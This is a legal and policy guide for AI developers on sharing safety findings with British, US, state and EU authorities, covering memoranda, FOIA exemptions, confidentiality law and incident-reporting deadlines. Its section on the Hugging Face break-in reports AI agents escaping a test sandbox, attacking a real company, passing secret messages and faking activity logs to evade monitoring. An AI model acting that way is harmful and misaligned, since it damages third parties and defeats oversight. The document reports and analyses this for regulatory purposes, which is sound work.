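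The memorandum lasts 36 months. It is voluntary, not legally binding, and does not affect any existing or future binding agreements. Signing it gives Google DeepMind no advantage or disadvantage in competing for government contracts. This clause is useful because the memorandum also discusses a version of Gemini for government departments.

The agreement with Google DeepMind has no general confidentiality clause. Its only rules on handling information concern data privacy, and they forbid the two sides from processing personal data together without a separate data-sharing agreement. These rules would matter if Google DeepMind wanted to show officials how real users had tried to misuse a model, but they don't protect test scores or training methods.

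In Google DeepMind's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) went further, writing that the company would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two sides would publish joint reports. They also described the memorandum as focused on safety and security research, which does not fit the published text well. There may be a second, narrower, unpublished document.

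### How the other memoranda compare

DSIT signed shorter memoranda with two other developers earlier in 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025).

| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" |
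| Exchange of findings | Continued research with UK AISI on abilities and security risks | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information | "Enhanced technical information exchange" on listed subjects |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Personal data only |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The memoranda are a poor guide to what companies share. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute disclosed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided deep access to their models, along with non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Neither company's memorandum mentions any of this.

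The terms that govern sharing are probably in unpublished access and confidentiality agreements. All three memoranda leave room for binding agreements, and companies would be unlikely to hand over details of their safeguards without one. But no such agreement is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether these agreements limit onward sharing or set deletion dates. A developer negotiating its own agreement can start from the clauses it would want in one with CAISI.

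Much of the daily exchange happens between engineers. A tester might find a way around a safeguard, send the prompts to the company's security team and try again after a fix. This is quick and useful, but sensitive details can spread through chat messages and calls that nobody thinks to mark as confidential. The agreement should cover conversations and messages as well as formal documents.

### The duty of confidence

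English law can protect a secret even without a written contract. Under the test from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, a 1969 case about a moped engine, someone who claims a breach of confidence normally has to show three things:

1. The information was confidential in nature, and not already public or trivial.
2. The recipient knew, or should have known, that it had to keep the information confidential.
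3. The recipient used or disclosed the information without permission, usually to the owner's harm.

An unreleased model's training method, sent to a named official in a file marked confidential, would easily meet the first two conditions, but a remark at a conference might not. A written agreement is still useful because it helps the developer avoid a dispute over what both sides understood, and it can restrict how the information is used even when nothing is leaked.

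A recipient accused of breaching the duty can argue that the disclosure was in the public interest, and this defence might succeed if a document showed that a company was hiding a serious danger. Remedies are also weaker against the government than against a private firm. A court can order a newspaper not to publish a secret, but under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 it generally cannot grant an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim. It can instead declare the developer's rights and award damages.

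### Requests under UK FOIA

Anyone in the world can ask the Cabinet Office for records that UK AISI holds, and the department normally has 20 working days to reply. Five exemptions to disclosure matter most for a developer's findings. Some are absolute, but for the others, officials may withhold a record only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

| Section of UK FOIA | What it covers | Separate public interest test? |
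|---|---|---|
| 41 | Information from someone outside the department, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that could succeed in court | No |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests | Yes |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 23 | Information that comes from, or relates to, the security bodies | No |
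| 27 | Information whose release would be likely to harm foreign relations, and confidential information from another state | Yes |

Section 41 gives good protection to documents that a developer sends. The public interest still matters, because a claim for breach of confidence can fail on that ground. The exemption's main weakness is that it covers only information that came from outside the department. It may therefore not cover UK AISI's own test results, except where they reveal something the company supplied. The same is true of contract terms, because both sides agreed them. Officials would have to rely on the commercial or national security exemption to withhold such results and terms, and weigh the public interest.

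Section 23 is the hardest exemption for a requester to overcome. In a response that relied on it, the National Archives noted that the information regulator supports a wide reading of "relates to". The listed bodies include GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which the National Cyber Security Centre is part of. A finding that the centre has helped to analyse is therefore very unlikely to be released through a records request. Preventing release is a bad reason on its own to involve the centre, because doing so brings in an intelligence agency that may have its own uses for the finding.

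There appears to be no published decision on a freedom of information request for UK AISI's agreements with developers or its confidential evaluations. The nearest example is a minor one from September 2024, when someone asked about a conference the institute was organising on AI safety frameworks. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records that the department replied within a week and released part of the information, but withheld the names of individual invitees as personal data. Developers can infer very little from this about how officials would treat a model's test scores, and neither the regulator nor a tribunal seems to have ruled on the question.

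Under UK FOIA, a company cannot veto the release of information it has shared. Official guidance encourages departments to consult the businesses concerned, but the department makes the decision. A developer's agreement should require prompt notice of any request and time to explain, passage by passage, what harm release would do. It helps to write that explanation when sending the document, while the people who understand it are still available.

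### The Official Secrets Acts

Criminal law also deters leaks. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants, including UK AISI's staff, and to government contractors. It criminalises damaging disclosures about defence, intelligence or international relations, and disclosures that help people commit crimes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the Act contains no public interest defence.

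Whether a leak would break this law depends on what was leaked. A working cyberattack might well fall within the Act. A company's release date or an ordinary training recipe probably would not, however valuable, so the developer would have to rely on its contract and the duty of confidence. The developer's own staff may also commit an offence if they pass on protected information that an official gave them in confidence, such as intelligence about a hostile group.

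The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts on spying. It made it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authority, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. The offence covers what developers fear most, the theft of a method by another state, but prosecution comes only after the secret has been lost.

### What the institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists evaluations of named models, open-source testing tools, research papers and an account of an incident in the institute's own testing. It gives no rule for what stays private, so outsiders have to infer the institute's practice from what it publishes.

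The public usually gets overall results and methods, as in the institute's published assessments of the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute can also combine results, as in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of evaluations. A combined figure can show how fast models are improving without disclosing any one company's unreleased score.

The institute sometimes publishes attack methods. In February 2026, for example, it described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer should therefore agree in advance how long it will have to fix a weakness before the institute publishes anything about it.

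Even a partial description of a method can reveal a lot. In October the institute reported tests of whether AI coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, the case for publishing a method with only a few steps removed gets weaker.

A company's decision to give the institute access may also stay private for a while. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question in January about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. This protects release plans but prevents Parliament from seeing which companies cooperate.

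The institute probably shares details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that defeat a safeguard, only with the developer. For instance, it has tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems but published only early lessons from that work.

Findings about cyberattacks may also go to the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute and the centre have published joint work, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that they were planning how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The public doesn't know what makes the institute send a finding to the centre, or whether it tells the developer first.

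Ministers can also make findings public. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported over the summer, but those were already well known. If an incident were confidential, the developer would want to see the wording before a minister spoke, though it could not expect to control it.

### Sharing with other countries

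UK AISI's closest link is with the United States. In April 2024 the two national institutes agreed to test models together, exchange research insights and staff, and share access to models (Donelan, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). They have since tested several models jointly. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that UK AISI was evaluating the newest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". That could mean ordinary technical cooperation, or that American officials had some say in when Britain got access.

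Agreements with other countries seem to cover mostly methods and general findings. Under the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, signed in May 2026, the two countries' institutes share information on what frontier models can do, research findings and good practice in testing, and may also exchange staff. The British institute has announced partnerships with France and Canada and issued a joint statement with Germany. It also belongs to an international network of similar bodies that compares ways of measuring AI.

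These public descriptions don't make clear whether an institute may pass on a company's confidential documents. Sharing a finding can reveal nearly as much as sharing the document it came from. If UK AISI tells Australian colleagues that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of network, it has disclosed the most sensitive part of the company's report.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set firmer limits on sharing the information it covers. Telecompaper reported that sharing abroad would be limited to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. There is no sign that this limit would apply to what developers voluntarily give UK AISI.

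Sending a report abroad also makes it subject to another country's law. A report sent from London to CAISI becomes a US government record, which people can request under US FOIA. A report sent from CAISI to London gains some protection in Britain, because UK FOIA and the Official Secrets Act 1989 both cover confidential information received from other states. An American developer must also check whether US export controls apply before it sends a model or technical data to London.

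The safest arrangement is for the developer to send each institute its own copy under a separate agreement, with both requiring the developer's consent before the institutes exchange anything more detailed than an overall result. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, as long as the developer hears about the transfer promptly.

### The worked case in Britain

The developer should give Document A, the test scores, to UK AISI under a binding confidentiality agreement with the Cabinet Office. CAISI will have the scores too, so both agreements should let the two institutes discuss them with each other. The developer should mark the passages that contain trade secrets and attach a short note on the harm that release would cause. As with CAISI, the agreement should also cover UK AISI's own results.

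Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, does not need to go to UK AISI. If a flaw threatens British hospitals or power networks, the developer should tell the National Cyber Security Centre about only that flaw. GCHQ has a published procedure, the Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The default is to disclose, but exceptions are allowed, so here too the software maker should know about the flaw before the developer tells the Centre.

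The institute needs only the general warning about Document C, the training method. Any British official who later needs the method itself should read it on the same terms as the American specialists. The developer should also get a written promise that the document's contents will not go to any other government, since an official could share them from notes or memory as easily as by sending a copy.

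## Filing the reports that state and European law require

Signing an agreement with CAISI or UK AISI is voluntary, but some reports are required by law. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to file certain reports, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws specify who receives each report and when it is due. They cover less than a developer might expect, because most of the state incident reports are due only after someone has been hurt.

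### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States imposed a broader federal reporting duty on AI companies for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence and gather information about them.

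Companies had to describe any training run, planned or under way, that would use more than 10^26 computing operations, and explain how they were protecting it from spies. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how the model performed in red-team tests, including tests of whether it could find software flaws or help with biological weapons. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them.

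In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it was training such a model or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Defense Production Act made it a crime to wilfully disclose confidential information collected this way, punishable by up to a year in prison.

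The bureau never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended developers' duty to report their models' dangerous abilities to the government before those abilities caused harm, and state laws have only partly replaced that duty.

### California's two reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

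The first report concerns critical safety incidents, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits to four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

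A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

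A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Cal OES report can be very short. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer can leave out prompts, attack code and training details, and can amend the report later.

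The second report covers models a company uses internally, perhaps months before their public release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. This is the closest state equivalent of the old federal duty. Both reports go through the secure portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

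Incident reports and reports on internal use are both exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES must also limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Cal OES or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first, but they don't need the developer's consent. The clause that allows this sharing does not mention reports on internal use, which suggests that Cal OES should not share them, though the act does not expressly forbid it.

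The exemption may have two gaps. It covers incident reports sent to Cal OES, so a 24-hour warning to a police force would depend on the protection given to police records. It also covers reports of critical safety incidents as the act defines them, so a voluntary report of a near miss sent through the portal may not get the same protection. A developer should ask Cal OES before sending one.

From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the names removed. So few companies build models this large that readers may be able to guess who was involved.

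A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them. The fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the fear of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger reason to comply.

Developers also can't fully control what the state learns. Staff who manage these risks may report directly to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a serious catastrophic danger or breaking the act. Developers cannot use confidentiality clauses in employment contracts to prevent these reports.

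### New York and Illinois

The two newer laws follow California's model but give developers much less time to file reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois act's definitions and thresholds are close to those in the other two laws.

| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Cal OES; for urgent cases, a suitable authority |
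| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with most duties by 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for urgent cases | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same four pieces of information as California's law, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A short description is enough, which helps because after three days a company may know what happened but not why. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

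In Illinois, a large frontier developer must report each incident to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls "the Agency", and to the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026). As in California, the emergency agency also receives regular summaries of risks from internal use. Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, says these are quarterly and that the agency will also receive audit reports. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, and an auditor's report could contain far more sensitive detail than an incident report.

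MS Law Group (2026) expected the Illinois act to take effect in January 2027 but most of its working requirements to begin by 2028, so developers should confirm the date for each duty with the agency. Since the law uses the same template as the others, developers should also plan for comparable fines.

California's records exemption applies only to California's agencies. New York's and Illinois's general records laws allow officials to withhold trade secrets, in addition to any protection in those states' AI laws. In Illinois, that protection applies only if the company claimed confidentiality when it supplied the information. A developer should therefore mark its trade secrets in every filing, and assume that state officials may show an incident report to federal officials.

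### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act covers more models than state law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when the model passes the EU threshold, or of when the provider learns that it will.

Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident can qualify even if only one person was injured and no one lost control of the model.

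For general-purpose models, the act sets no number of days and requires reports "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories also commit to tracking and documenting incidents throughout a model's life, not only after release. The time allowed, which Jones Day (2025) gives as two to fifteen days, depends on the harm:

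- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

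The AI Office also receives more technical material than any of the states. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must send the office a safety and security report on each covered model before putting the model on the market. The report describes the risks the company identified, how it assessed them and what it did about them. The company may redact the office's copy only where national security law requires it to. The act separately lets the office request technical documentation, which includes the methods used in training. The office can therefore legally demand trade secrets that a developer would never have to send to California.

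Article 78 of the act protects this material. Authorities must respect trade secrets and other confidential business information, request only data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may exchange it among themselves, and with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. The EU's access-to-documents law has an exception for commercial interests, which does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

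These duties began in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is many times the maximum fine in any of the three states.

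### Does federal law override the states?

No federal law overrides the three state acts. Congress rejected a ban on state AI regulation in 2025. Later that year, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to pass one through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. President Trump then signed an executive order that put pressure on states with AI laws, and Government Technology reported that states could lose federal broadband money if they did not comply. That threat may influence legislators, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers still have to file their reports.

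Illinois passed its law after that order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treated the three state laws as the country's enacted rules for frontier models and compared them.

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet that standard would violate California law. The early-access framework for models with cyber capabilities is a poor candidate for designation because it is secret and deals with access before release.

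Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body such as CAISI. A nondisclosure agreement that banned a company from revealing anything about a federal test might therefore excuse it from telling California about an incident during that test. No court appears to have considered this, and a non-binding memorandum would probably not count as a contract. Developers should avoid the problem by including an exception for legally required reports in every federal agreement.

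### A timeline for one incident

Suppose a developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU code. Its model is above the state training threshold, and it both sells the model in Europe and uses it internally. At 9 a.m. California time on Monday 6 March 2028, when all four laws should be fully in effect, the developer discovers that agents running on the model have escaped its control. They have disabled the computers of a hospital group with sites in all three states and in Belgium. One patient is injured and others are in immediate danger.

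| Due, in California time | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m. | California's 24-hour warning | Police or another suitable authority |
| Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois report, on the 24-hour deadline | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Wednesday 8 March, 3 p.m. | First EU report, two days after discovery | AI Office |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | New York report, on the 72-hour deadline | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
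| Tuesday 21 March | California's 15-day report | Cal OES |
| Wednesday 5 April | First EU update, if the incident is still unresolved | AI Office |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Final EU report | AI Office |

The shorter Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois Senate Democrats, who describe it as an alternative to the 72-hour one. The EU deadline falls at 3 p.m. because that is midnight in Brussels.

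The European deadline depends on how the company classifies the harm. If the hospitals recovered quickly enough that the disruption was not irreversible, the company would still have to report the cyberattack by Saturday 11 March. When the facts are unclear, the company should report by the earlier deadline and correct the report afterwards.

It makes sense for the developer to write one short factual statement on the first day and use it in every filing. Officials in different places may compare the filings, and SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The developer should also record who knew about the incident and exactly when it was discovered, because most deadlines run from discovery.

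### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known AI incident of 2026 did not trigger a report under SB 53. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from the two companies and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave limited access.

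The first three kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, since nobody was hurt and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception by a model, is harder to rule out. The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception against the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring.

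The state's conclusion can still be right, because deception is reportable only if it also materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did here. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and hundreds of agents were attacking a real company, but they were trying to find the answers to a test. Cal OES told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That does not settle how the agency would interpret the deception clause in a harder case.

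The case also shows a weakness in deadlines that start at discovery, which may give a developer that monitors its models poorly more time to report than one that monitors them closely. OpenAI has maintained that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Yet the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

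It is less clear whether European rules required a report. A cyberattack on another company is the sort of event the EU code is meant to cover, but at least one of the models involved was unreleased, and it is uncertain whether any of the others were on the EU market in time for the code to apply. The Commission also had no enforcement powers until August. There is no public record of a report to the AI Office, although OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

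California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The front page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices, according to Lecher (2026) in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. An incident can therefore lead to a major lawsuit even if it falls below the reporting threshold.

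No incident report under any of these laws appears to have become public, and no regulator is known to have fined a developer for failing to file one. The closest thing to a test of SB 53 concerned a developer's safety framework, not an incident report. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and was confident it had complied.

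The silence could mean that few incidents have qualified, or that companies are not reporting them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have covered the break-in, and OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The most effective way to do that would be to make serious near misses reportable, since the Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning that officials would want before anyone is hurt.

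### Required reports in the worked case

The developer's three documents describe abilities and flaws, not an incident, so none of them triggers an incident report. The developer may still have to include some of their contents in other filings.

If its staff already use the unreleased model, the developer should include the conclusions of any catastrophic-risk assessment that draws on Document A, the test scores, in its next summary for Cal OES. It should do the same in its summary for Illinois once that duty begins. It can state how serious the risk is without attaching the scores. It will need to give the AI Office a fuller account of its testing before selling the model in Europe.

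These laws do not require the developer to send Document B, the list of unpatched flaws, to a state or to the AI Office unless someone uses the model to exploit a flaw and causes enough harm.

No state report requires Document C, the training method. The AI Office could request it as part of the model's technical documentation, so the developer should prepare a version with the trade secrets marked. If the office does request it, the developer can ask why the office strictly needs the method and offer a less detailed description first. The developer should not simply refuse, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a formal request.

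## Keeping shared findings out of US public records

Once a developer sends a finding to a federal agency, the agency's copy becomes a government record. Anyone, including a journalist, a competitor or a foreign citizen, can request it under US FOIA without giving a reason. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA must refuse requests from foreign governments, but CAISI has no such rule.

FOIA has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for a developer's findings.

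| Exemption | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | A company cannot classify its own papers |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | The other statute must cover the document in question |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the government | May not cover the government's own test results |
| 5 | Agencies' internal advice and deliberation | Does not cover what a company sends in |

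None of the nine FOIA exemptions covers dangerous information in general. Agencies used to withhold unclassified security details under Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stored at a naval base. To keep a hazardous finding out of public records, a developer therefore has to rely on an exemption that Congress wrote for another purpose.

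### How a request reaches a submission

FOIA applies to records that an agency has created or obtained and still controls. If officials read a file on the developer's own servers and keep no copy, the agency usually has nothing to release except their notes. The law applies to ONCD but not to the president's closest staff.

A request normally goes through these steps:

1. The agency searches its files. It has 20 working days to decide what to release, and can take longer in unusual circumstances.
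2. If it finds a company's confidential information and is considering release, it notifies the company.
3. It removes the exempt passages and releases whatever it can reasonably separate from them.
4. A dissatisfied requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

Agencies often take much longer than this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog hit a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education averaged 171 days to complete a simple request. A developer should not rely on delay, because a requester can go to court once the deadline has passed. The judge then decides afresh whether an exemption applies, and the agency must prove that it does. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado recently applied these rules in a dispute over Justice Department emails.

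An agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. This helps when confirming that a report exists would reveal a secret, such as that a company had told the NSA about a new way to break encryption.

### Classified information and other statutes

Exemption 1 is hard to overcome because judges usually defer to officials about harm to national security. But it protects a company document only if the government classifies the information in it. Officials can sometimes classify information even after someone requests it, though stricter rules then apply.

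Exemption 3 applies only when another statute leaves officials no choice about withholding information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or identifies particular types of material to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also refer specifically to Exemption 3.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (July 2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records. One lets the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, withhold certain technical data with military uses. The NSA can also withhold information about its own activities under a 1959 law. A developer's test scores may therefore be better protected at the NSA than at CAISI.

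The list has no entry for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects certain information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The department leaves out statutes that no court has considered, so the omission doesn't suggest that a court would reject the Act. A court would probably accept the 2015 Act under Exemption 3 for the information it covers, because Congress referred to that exemption in the Act. A requester would have a better chance of winning by arguing that a particular document falls outside the Act.

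### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act is the main protection for a developer's own documents. It covers trade secrets, which federal courts in Washington, D.C., define for this purpose as secret, commercially valuable production methods that result from innovation or substantial effort. It also covers other commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that the government obtained from an outside source.

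The Supreme Court defined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from food stamps. Under a 1974 test, the government had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The trial judge found that it had not shown this and ordered disclosure, and a grocery trade group appealed.

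The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test. It held that information is confidential at least when two conditions hold:

- its owner customarily and actually keeps it private;
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

The shops met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information still qualifies without an assurance. Under Justice Department guidance, an assurance can be implied from the circumstances, such as an agency's long practice of keeping similar documents secret. A developer can avoid this dispute by getting a written assurance before it sends anything. A nondisclosure agreement cannot override FOIA, but it is strong evidence that the government promised confidentiality.

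Under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The amendment did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper made its request in 2011. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interests. Under that ruling, an agency has to explain how release would harm those interests, which restores part of the test that *Argus Leader* removed. Some trial judges have required less, treating the loss of secrecy itself as sufficient harm.

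Exemption 4 could fail to protect an AI developer in three situations. CAISI might produce the information itself by testing the model, in which case the government did not obtain it from a company, although the government could still withhold passages that reveal what the company supplied. The developer might already have published similar information, for example in the safety report that accompanies a new model. Or the developer might publish the information, such as test scores, a few months after sharing it.

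The third risk is that a court decides the information isn't commercial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that information does not become commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. That case concerned the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions. A training method would easily count as commercial, but a model's answer about a pathogen might not.

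### Internal deliberation

Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include drafts, legal advice, and opinions that officials exchange before making a decision. A CAISI scientist's memo on whether a model is dangerous would usually qualify, but the agency's final decision would not. The agency also generally has to release facts it can separate from the opinions.

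The exemption also covers some communications with the president and close advisers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) applied it to agencies' voter registration plans, which an executive order had required them to send to a White House adviser.

A developer's submission does not count as an internal government document, even if officials asked for it. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal documents because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. A company that wants permission to release a model is in much the same position.

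### Marking, notice and lawsuits to block release

A developer should mark confidential passages when it sends a document. The markings show that it treats the information as private, and they help trigger its right to notice under a 1987 executive order. An agency that is considering releasing a company's confidential information must normally tell the company and give it time to object. If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why and notify the company before releasing the document.

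The Commerce Department's rules, which apply to NIST, require companies to make markings in good faith. The markings expire after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.

As in Britain, the developer should prepare its objections to disclosure when it submits the document. The objections should describe specific harm, for example that a table would show a rival which training stage produced most of a model's hacking ability and save the rival months of experiments. Saying only that "competitors would benefit" is too vague.

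If the agency still intends to release the information, the developer can sue to block the release, in what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. The developer therefore has to show that some other law forbids the release. It normally relies on the Trade Secrets Act and sues under the Administrative Procedure Act.

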